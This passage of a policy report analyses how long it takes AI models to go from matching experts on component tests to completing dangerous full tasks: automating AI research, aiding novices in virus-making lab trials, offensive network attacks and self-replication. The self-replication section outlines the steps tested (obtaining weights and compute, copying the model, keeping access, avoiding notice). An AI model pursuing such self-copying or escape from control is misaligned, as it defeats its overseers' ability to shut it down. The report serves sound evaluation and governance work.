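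The estimates for the other gaps rest on much less data. To estimate the gap for feedback loops, Jurkovic compared how models did on METR's messier and tidier tasks. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate in February 2025 was about 60%, a rate models had passed on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the delay was seven months. Jurkovic still estimated a gap of only three months, partly on the grounds that a system that could already finish month-long projects would have learned much of what it needed. That is a large reduction to make without evidence from systems that could do such projects.

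Adding up medians also understates the risk of a long delay. Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap is 0.8 to 45 months. The forecast uses a lognormal distribution, so the median is 6 months but the average is about 21.

### Why the calendar time is shorter

The totals are based on the 2024 pace of AI research, which better AI systems would speed up. In the forecast, half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms, and help from AI speeds up only the algorithms. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that algorithms would improve between 5% and 60% faster than in 2024 once a model saturated RE-Bench. Lifland expected them to improve 8.5 times as fast as in 2024 by the time a superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times.

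With Lifland's medians, AI as a whole would progress about 9% faster than in 2024 at the start of the gaps, 1.6 times as fast halfway through, and 4.75 times as fast at the end (0.5 + 0.5 × 8.5). If the speed-up grows along the curve that the forecasters intended, the 42.5 months shrink to about 26. The same calculation shortens Jurkovic's 32.6 months to 22, and FutureSearch's 74.6 months to 45 if Lifland's figure for the final speed-up also applies to FutureSearch's forecast.

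These results are simplified. The full simulation drew each gap at random from its range, slowed the growth of computing power from 2029, and moved the date about a month earlier because companies' internal models are stronger than the ones they sell.

The 30-fold speed and low cost are important to a company that wants to replace its engineers, but a system achieves them only after it can do the work. If lead time ends at the first full success, the totals exclude the cost and speed row. At the 2024 pace, they are 36 months for Lifland, 27 for Jurkovic and 61 for FutureSearch.

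### The case for a longer gap

FutureSearch expected the time horizon to grow slightly faster than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but expected all the other gaps to take longer to close. Its overall median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the disagreement in an online post.

They disagreed most about the feedback gap. Developers train models on tasks where a test or a human rater can quickly distinguish good work from bad. In the original RE-Bench experiments, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about three times. Agents got part of their results by adjusting the starting settings and seeing what raised the score, which doesn't work on tasks that return no score. Schwarz also argued that if a task takes a person six months, building an AI system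 to do it can hardly take less, because developers need about that long to produce good examples or to verify the system's output.

FutureSearch also doubted that a model's ability to handle large codebases would grow as smoothly as its time horizon. It thought a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line program might differ in kind from a small change and require new training methods. It expected the cost of running a model of a given ability to fall tenfold a year, and thought the other forecasters' faster trends would not last. Much of its allowance for unforeseen problems was for communication, since a team of agents has to decide who does what and how to combine the parts.

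The Bun rewrite weakens some of these arguments. In May 2026, 13 months after the forecast, agents translated a 535,000-line program in eleven days. This came close to the milestone for engineering complexity, which also allowed clear instructions and ready-made tests. Lifland's median estimates had put that milestone 21 months after RE-Bench saturation at the 2024 pace, and the forecasters' trend line did not reach saturation until 2026. The rewrite shows that developers don't always need examples as long as the task, and that people don't have to spend six months checking six months' worth of work when tests exist. As a single supervised success, it doesn't show 80% reliability across many kinds of project.

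The argument about feedback has held up better. When Epoch AI gave models its staff's assignments, none of the results met the standard it expects of an employee. The Bun rewrite is only seven months old, so it is too early to say whether this gap will last the 18 months that FutureSearch expected.

### Gaps that nobody has listed

A sum of gaps can include only known weaknesses. In April 2025, models were known to struggle with large codebases and vague instructions. Once a system overcomes those weaknesses, its users may discover that it fails at something they had never thought to test, because no earlier system got that far. Lifland admitted being repeatedly surprised by how fast models improved on easily scored tasks and by how little this changed real work.

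The forecast accounts for this objection in its last row, which makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. No data support these shares, and a forecaster who took the objection seriously could defend a much larger share.

The list could also overstate the delay, because adding the rows assumes that models close the gaps one after another. A single improvement might close several. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy after its predecessor scored zero, even though people could have listed several things the older model lacked. The forecasters allowed for some overlap by giving small numbers to skills that a system would mostly have learned already, but they still added those numbers.

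### What the forecasters corrected

Lifland revised the forecast in May 2025, after criticism from Peter Johnson. The median date for a superhuman coder in the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, which accounted for eight months of the shift, was a better treatment of diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more research than the last.

In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a programming error that had made AI's help arrive too early in their model. In their example, algorithms should have been improving 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. The error had moved the median by about nine months. Lifland had also made a mistake in reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it would have given an estimate of nine to 22 months for that gap from the same data, instead of 6.9. On December 31 the team published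 a replacement model and added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

Correcting these errors moved the expected date by more than a year without any new evidence about what AI could do. Researchers often revise forecasts, and publishing the code made the errors possible to find. But on The Last Ones, the lead time from the first expert-level exercise to the first finished attack was only twelve months. A government that had planned a halt around the April 2025 figures would have been relying on numbers too imprecise to measure an interval that short.

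Naam compared the time horizons in the related *AI 2027* scenario with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's, a gap of nearly seven doublings, or two years at the latest doubling rate. This is strong evidence that the scenario's task lengths do not describe real work.

It is weaker evidence against the timeline forecast, because Lifland had expected this kind of discrepancy. In a separate calculation based only on time horizons, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work but ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks, a factor of 20. The factors of 33 and 41 that Naam found for horizons extrapolated from METR's data would roughly double Lifland's adjustment.

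### Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed

Forecasters in 2025 had to guess how much AI would speed up AI research, but in 2026 METR tried to measure it at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

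The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when all developers' models were included. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

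METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If that share is right, AI help alone makes Anthropic's models improve about 1.8 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year.

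Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

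METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, points in the same direction. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, a task much like those in RE-Bench. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI help, so the speed-up measures the gain from a few months of AI progress. The experiment was a pilot and used the sort of task models do best, so it can't show how much faster a whole research program would go.

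### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by observing or expecting a large enough speed-up. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

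In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed such a speed-up from current models.

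An early warning is meant to prompt action before there is proof, which gives a company more time to prepare. But a state that had promised to halt could easily dispute a finding based on an expectation. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's confidence interval, so whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two in August was largely a matter of judgment. A finding about models that don't exist yet would be even easier to dispute.

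### Where the models still fall short

METR's results for AI research show the same divide between work that a computer can check and work that people have to judge. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. On an open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

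In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and METR staff judged the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

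The models have still improved at this work. METR rated the evaluations that models designed a year ago "clearly below the bar", and those designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero because, like a count of finished attacks on The Last Ones, it doesn't show progress until models can nearly complete the task. Quality ratings show progress earlier, but they depend on the raters, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

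Designing a useful evaluation requires some of the judgment that the definition of a superhuman coder leaves to people. A company could therefore have superhuman coders while its staff were still rejecting research ideas from its models. Full automation of AI research would come later than the arrival of superhuman coders, which Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch were trying to forecast.

### Harm before full automation

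That delay may give less protection than it seems. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%".

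In May, METR published its criticism in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR accepted the conclusion, mostly because of outside evidence such as its own tests, but found that the survey gave little support for it. METR also objected to the reasoning, because research could speed up enough to create the same dangers without being fully automated. This could happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction.

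The arithmetic of research differs here from that of a network attack. An attacker without human help who fails at one step fails altogether, but in a research team people can do the steps that the AI can't. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s).

An AI that does three-quarters of the work three times as fast doubles the speed of research. If it does 90% of the work ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast, even though people still do the remaining tenth. The gain is smaller when experiments have to wait for computing power, because faster programming doesn't increase the supply of chips.

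METR's measurements at Anthropic fit this account. On the forecasters' intended curve, with Lifland's medians, a 1.8-fold speed-up from AI would mean that models were about 60% of the way from saturating RE-Bench to a superhuman coder. Yet METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of this. The speed-up has probably come earlier than the forecast assumed, while many of the gaps remain.

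The lead time between AI systems matching experts on research engineering tests and automating AI research depends on how much automation is required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, roughly matched the median expert's eight hours of work on RE-Bench, and METR finished its assessment of Anthropic 20 months after that release. The lead time may already be over if it ends when AI help makes research progress about twice as fast. Full automation has not happened, and the 2025 forecasts allow for years more before it does.

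A speed-up has no single moment of first success, so states would have to agree on how large a speed-up should prompt them to act. METR suggested tracking measures that change earlier, such as how efficiently algorithms use computing power and how much companies spend on each input to research. If states waited for a superhuman coder before halting, AI would by then be progressing almost five times as fast as in 2024, by Lifland's median estimates, and each month of negotiation would allow almost five months of progress at the 2024 rate.

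## Biological weapons and self-replication, where the full task is rarely tested

For biological weapons and self-replication, testers have used component tasks and harmless substitutes, because they can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it copies itself and survives, or ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. The start of the lead time is therefore much better documented than its end. Cyberattacks are different, because testers can attack a simulated network as often as they like and at worst have to rebuild it.

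The end-to-end task is also slightly different in biology, because most of the concern is about a person doing the laboratory work with advice from an AI model. Researchers therefore measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with AI help than without it.

### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to carry out laboratory methods and work out what went wrong in an experiment. Virology experts wrote the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

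By other tests, the lead time in biology could have started in early 2024 or still not have started in August 2025. The AI Security Institute found that models first beat biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024, on laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, and on troubleshooting with photographs in mid-2025. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3, the best model on a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, still scored below the median expert in August 2025.

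By late 2026 these tests were of little use as a warning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where experts scored 31% and the models scored between 48% and 61%. Because even the weakest model beat the experts by 17 points, the score can't show which model is closest to being dangerous.

AI also helps beginners a great deal with written and computer-based work. In an AI Security Institute study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

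### Trials in a real laboratory

The first laboratory trials were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one with ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. They had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time.

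A much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and as many attempts as they liked, but no human guidance. Three core tasks represented making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they made was harmless.

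Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives the completion rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5% | 7% |

Only nine people completed all three, four with AI and five without, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI help could have cut the rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. In percentage points, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 10 to a gain of about 7.

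That is still enough to rule out what many people expected. In a survey before the results were known, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people would finish with AI and 12% without, a gain of 15 points. They overestimated both how many people would finish and how much AI would help.

The trial gives more evidence that AI helps with individual steps than with the full task. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and those in the AI group who kept cells alive did so sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

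The chain rule underestimates how many participants finished everything. Multiplying the three success rates gives 2% for the AI group and 1% for the internet group, but the true figures were 5% and 7%. One reason is that participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the virus rate already includes the cell step. Another is probably that people who were good at one task were also good at the others.

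"First success" also can't mark the end of the lead time here, because people without any AI help succeeded too. The end point has to be a stated amount of uplift, such as a 15-point rise in the completion rate. By that standard, the lead time had not ended in August 2025, at least for these novices, these models and this harmless procedure.

### Hands-on skill, materials and time

Feedback in a laboratory is much slower than in a network attack. At Los Alamos, participants had to wait overnight to learn whether their first day's work had succeeded. A better model can't make cells grow faster, and in an eight-week trial participants can try again only a limited number of times after an experiment fails. Some participants who failed would presumably have succeeded with another few months.

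Laboratory work also depends on things that are hard to put into text, such as how a healthy culture looks. Both groups in the large trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. While designing their study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound as well as text, but its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button that the machine didn't have. In the large trial, heavy users of AI did no better than light users on the only task with enough successes to check. In the AI Security Institute's own studies, however, novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, though the institute has not published completion rates.

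Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle that the trials barely tested. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and chose from an inventory. Someone acting alone would first have to find a laboratory and obtain everything in it, perhaps from suppliers who question the orders.

Researchers now dispute how much of the gap comes from hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations in November 2026. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for the DNA task, of whom only 12 succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

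The models caused many of those bad plans, and planning required no laboratory skill. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as ordering materials. If all of them had received a sound plan and 41% had then succeeded, the completion rate for the task would have been about 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who ended up with a good plan may also have been the more careful workers. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have made a visible difference.

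The advice has also improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on lab inexperience to prevent misuse, since the simplest routes need only basic skills. Their argument rests on their own years of laboratory work, though, and most participants in the 2025 trial failed at basic skills.

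Automation could remove some of the need for skilled hands. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents already outperform the median expert on laboratory automation tasks. Most laboratories have yet to benefit much. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the company released a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November because earlier tests used images chosen for scientific papers and may have missed how ambiguous everyday results are.

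Only another trial can establish how much uplift the newer models give. Rodriguez and colleagues think it could find more uplift than the 2025 trial did.

### Self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to new machines and keep running there would be hard to switch off. The AI Security Institute tests the skills needed for this with a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. All are simplified versions of what a model would have to do on the real internet.

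The institute has published success rates over time for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model that averages over 60% on 11 tasks must have succeeded at least once on at least seven of them. Applied to the institute's tasks, a rule like Anthropic's (one success in ten tries on half of the tasks) would have triggered a warning by the summer of 2025 at the latest, though these are not the tasks Anthropic had in mind in 2023.

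The average is a poor guide to how often a model would complete the whole chain, because models did well at the early stages and struggled with the later ones. If a model succeeded 60% of the time in each of the four areas, and the areas were independent, it would get through all four 13% of the time. If it instead succeeded 90% of the time in two areas and 30% in the other two, the average would be the same, but it would get through all four only 7% of the time. Neither figure accounts for the model also having to avoid notice throughout.

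AISI has not reported a model completing self-replication from start to finish. In December 2025, it judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, and noted that the skills involved had improved only in controlled, simplified environments. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to. As of late October 2026, its blog listed no newer replication results.

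### Lead times that have not ended

When the eight-week laboratory trial ended, 144 of the 153 participants (94%) had not completed all three core tasks, and nobody knows how long they would have needed. Averaging the finishing times of only the other nine would therefore underestimate how long a typical novice needs.

Statisticians call such unfinished records *right-censored*, because they give only a minimum for the lead time. If AI systems matched experts on the component tasks 20 months ago and still can't do the whole task, the lead time is more than 20 months, but it could be 21 months or ten years.

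Leaving these cases out makes the typical lead time look shorter, because the longest lead times are the most likely to be unfinished. Five of the lead times measured in network attacks, software and mathematics have ended, after 12, 15, 16, 23 and 28 months, with a median of 16. Two others had not ended when last checked. The one from research engineering tests to fully automated AI research had lasted 20 months, and the one from software tests to work that meets Epoch AI's standard for an employee had lasted 21. Three of the seven are under 20 months, so the median is the fourth shortest, which must be between 20 and 23 months however long the unfinished two turn out to be.

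Hong and colleagues dealt with the same problem with Kaplan–Meier curves, a method from medical research that counts each case only for as long as someone was observing it. Applied to the seven lead times, the method gives a median of 23 months. A government that collected only finished cases would have underestimated the typical lead time by seven months. Seven cases with such different thresholds are too few to predict anything about biology.

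The minimum lead time can be counted only up to the most recent test of the full task, and such tests are rare in these two fields. In virology, the large trial ended in August 2025, a few months after o3 beat the virologists in early 2025, so it shows only that the lead time from that result was longer than a few months. If the count starts in mid-2024, when models first beat experts in the AI Security Institute's troubleshooting tests, the minimum is about a year. No AI-assisted biological attack has followed in the more than a year and a half since o3's result, but that doesn't extend the minimum, because the absence of an attack is not a test of the full task.

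The minimum lead time is even shorter for self-replication. It is roughly zero if the starting threshold is a 60% success rate on the simplified tasks, because models first reached that rate in the newest published results. The real lead time may be long, or it may have ended during 2026 without a published test to show it.

### What a safe stand-in leaves out

A test that stands in for making a weapon has to be harmless, which usually makes it easier. The virus in the large trial can't multiply by itself, and Active Site notes that scientists generally consider it simpler to make than influenza. Participants also did the three tasks separately rather than as one project. The work that the trial treated as the whole task is therefore only a set of component tasks compared with making a weapon, just as attacking a simulated network without defenders is only part of attacking a well-guarded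 company.

Suppose testers treat the lead time as over once half of novices with AI can complete the stand-in task. If the real task had three more steps, each with a 50% chance of success, only about 6% of novices with AI would complete it (0.5⁴), so the measured lead time would end before the real one did.

A useful stand-in should be so hard that almost nobody finishes it without AI, because otherwise AI can make little difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues used a safe task, but volunteers who had only the internet could mostly complete it once staff helped those who got stuck. The researchers suggest making a safe task artificially harder, for example by limiting the time or mislabeling samples.

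A trial can also make the lead time look longer than it is. Participants in the 2025 trial had 156 hours of laboratory time and were not allowed to study at home. Four in ten of those who had AI never gave it a photograph of their work. A determined person could take a year, learn to use the models properly and start with some training. METR, which helped to run the trial, says it is not yet known whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. It wants researchers to begin pilot studies of people who are already experts. If AI helps experts more than beginners, the lead time could end first for experts, whom these laboratory trials did not include.

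More frequent trials would reduce the uncertainty. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while the participants were still working. METR proposes running trials about twice a year. Even at that rate, the first trial to find large uplift would show only that the lead time had ended sometime in the roughly six months since the previous trial.

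## What the cases have in common and how well full success can be forecast

The lead times measured so far range from 2 to 28 months, and in four cases nobody has reported the end.

| Component milestone | End-to-end milestone | Months | Model generations | End seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert-level cyber exercise, April 2025 | First completed attack on The Last Ones, April 2026 | 12 | 5 | Yes |
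| Half the steps of The Last Ones, February 2026 | First completed attack on The Last Ones, April 2026 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| First completed attack on The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, September 2026 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 67% on HumanEval, March 2023 | About half of SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | 23 | 4 | Yes |
| About half of SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | Bun rewrite, May 2026 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
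| 92% on school word problems, March 2023 | IMO gold, July 2025 | 28 | 5 | Yes |
| IMO gold, July 2025 | Yang–Mills proof, by November 2026 | 16 | 8 | Yes |
| About half of SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | Work that meets Epoch AI's standard for an employee | over 21 | over 7 | No |
| Expert level on RE-Bench, February 2025 | Full automation of AI research | over 20 | over 6 | No |
| Better than experts at laboratory troubleshooting, mid-2024 | AI help adds 15 points to novices' completion rate | over 12 | – | Not by August 2025 |
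| 60% on self-replication tasks, summer 2025 | Self-replication from start to finish | unknown | – | No published test |

The generation counts follow OpenAI's numbered releases for mathematics and Zero Energy, and Anthropic's for the other cases. Each count could be off by one or two, depending on which releases someone considers major.

Eleven cases are too few for a typical lead time to mean much. After allowing for unfinished cases, the median was 23 months for seven of them and 16 months for all eleven. The median falls mainly because the other four include two short lead times from network attacks. Someone planning for attacks on company networks would do better to use the table's three network rows, which range from 2 to 12 months, than an average that also covers unrelated tasks such as school word problems.

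### A stricter component test leaves less time

The first two rows end with the same event and differ only in where they start. Other starting points are just as defensible. Measured from late 2025, when models could solve half of the apprentice-level exercises, the lead time is about five months.

A very strict test of component tasks can make the lead time negative. On METR's curve, a model that is 99% reliable at one-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of about 200 hours. At the latest doubling time, earlier models would have reached a 50% success rate on a 20-hour task a year before. A government that waited for near-perfect component scores would therefore get its warning long after models could complete the full task half the time.

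The way testers count attempts matters as much as the pass mark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of the medium and hard single challenges at least once, 7 of 11 multi-stage scenarios, and 19 of 197 challenges on real targets. When Irregular later averaged over attempts, the model's score on the multi-stage scenarios was only 27%. A rule set to trigger at half of the scenarios would have triggered in July 2026 if one success per scenario was enough, but not until GPT-6 Astra in September if it used the average.

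Results on Cybench, a set of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, show the same problem more starkly. *CT0* (2026) reports that the strongest models solve more than 80% of 33 whole challenges when they get three attempts and hundreds of interactions per attempt. When the researchers split the 40 challenges into 171 subtasks and allowed one attempt at each on a fixed budget, the best score was 56.1%. Comparing the two figures without accounting for these different conditions would suggest that AI is better at the whole task than at its parts.

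### Biases in the list

Every pairing in the table was chosen in hindsight. School word problems are paired with an Olympiad gold medal because AI has now succeeded at both, but nobody had identified them as the component tasks and the end-to-end task in March 2023. A list drawn up in 2023 would probably have included goals that AI still hasn't reached, and its lead times would have been longer.

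The time until the first success also depends partly on how far beyond current models' abilities the designers set the task. They aim for tasks that the best current models can start but not finish, since a test that every model passes or fails completely cannot rank them. AISI built Zero Energy after a model had finished The Last Ones, and if it had chosen a different idea of "harder", the five months between them could have been two or twenty. The difficulty of real targets is not set to suit current models. Some company networks are easier than The Last Ones, and some are harder than anything AISI has built.

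The table holds much less evidence than eleven separate experiments would, partly because the cases share models. Both starting points in March 2023 come from GPT-4, and three others come from the models of early 2025. If one developer finds a better way to train agents, several lead times end early together. Three of the end points are also starting points for other cases, so an unusually early success shortens one lead time and lengthens the next.

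### What separates short lead times from long ones

Six of the seven finished lead times ended with a result a computer could check. In the seventh, the Olympiad, people graded the proofs against a settled standard. Such checks help because most current agents are poor at noticing and undoing early errors, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail. But people also run more tests in fields where results are easy to check, so they notice success there sooner, which exaggerates the difference between fields.

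Biology is the only case with physical steps, which limit how many attempts can be made in a month. Its lead time could still end quickly if the models' advice improves.

When a single step is the bottleneck, the lead time is hard to predict but not necessarily long, and a final score is not enough to identify that step. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked poor at reusing what it had found earlier in a task, but it had mostly failed to reach the point where there was anything to reuse. Evaluators can tell these two problems apart by starting the agent from a prepared checkpoint. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) found that software can detect partial progress from an agent's logs without a person reading each run, although someone must first write a good list of milestones for each route to the goal.

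None of the cases includes a defender who fights back. Opposition could lengthen a lead time for two reasons. Models have been slow to improve at evasion, and defenders can use AI too, so the end-to-end task may get harder while models improve, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical proof stays the same.

### Months and model generations

In each of the three fields with two successive lead times, the second was shorter. Lead times fell from 23 months to 15 in software, from 28 to 16 in mathematics, and from 12 to 5 in network attack, so the second was between 42% and 65% as long as the first. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about 3.6, or 51% of the earlier figure, so faster progress alone could explain the shorter lead times.

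The choice of end point could also explain it. If the second lead time in software were measured to the first work that meets Epoch AI's standard, instead of to the Bun rewrite, it would already be 21 months long and still running. The comparison also includes only fields in which two lead times have ended, so it leaves out slow fields.

The number of generations rose from 4 to 5 in software and from 5 to 8 in mathematics, but fell from 5 to 2 in network attack. Companies now release models much more often, so a lead time of the same length includes more releases. OpenAI alone released four models between April and November 2026.

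Counting only whole-numbered GPT releases as generations gives a different answer. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5. By this count, each of the two lead times in mathematics is roughly one generation, so the lead time looks constant even though it shrank in months. A treaty should not measure its warning in generations, because a company can change the count by choosing a different name.

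### Estimating the whole from tests of the parts

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated what AI can do. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer than it did, while biologists and forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. No single correction would have fixed both errors, which is one reason to want a forecasting method based on test results.

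In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for estimating how often an agent would complete a whole task. Testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, measure how often it reaches the next, and multiply the rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks, mostly from a benchmark for general assistants. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone.

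The estimates were good when a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. Only one of the ten true success rates fell outside the 97.5% interval. When any correct final answer counted, seven fell outside, and the estimates were consistently too low because agents reached the answer in ways that the fixed list of milestones left out. An attacker doesn't have to follow the listed milestones either, so multiplying milestone rates could make a dangerous model look further from success than it is.

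Phuong's second method did worse. An expert chooses among the model's suggestions at each step, and testers lower their estimate according to how far down the list the expert had to go. The formula never gives a step more than a 50% chance of success, even if the expert takes the first suggestion, so a ten-step task on which the model needed no help would get an estimate of about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). Højmark and colleagues found little relation between these estimates and the true success rates.

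Early in a lead time, every attempt usually fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what can be concluded from such a record. Their example comes from Phuong's tests, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times out of ten at each of four milestones. Suppose a government wants 97.5% confidence that a model has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. If the model must start over after every failure, the record supports that conclusion for up to 169 attempts at single milestones, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10 attempts.

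The difference comes from how fast the risk grows with more attempts. Let p be a small chance of success at each of k milestones, and B the number of attempts. The chance of finishing is roughly

B × pᵏ

if failures erase all progress, and

(B × p)ᵏ ÷ k!

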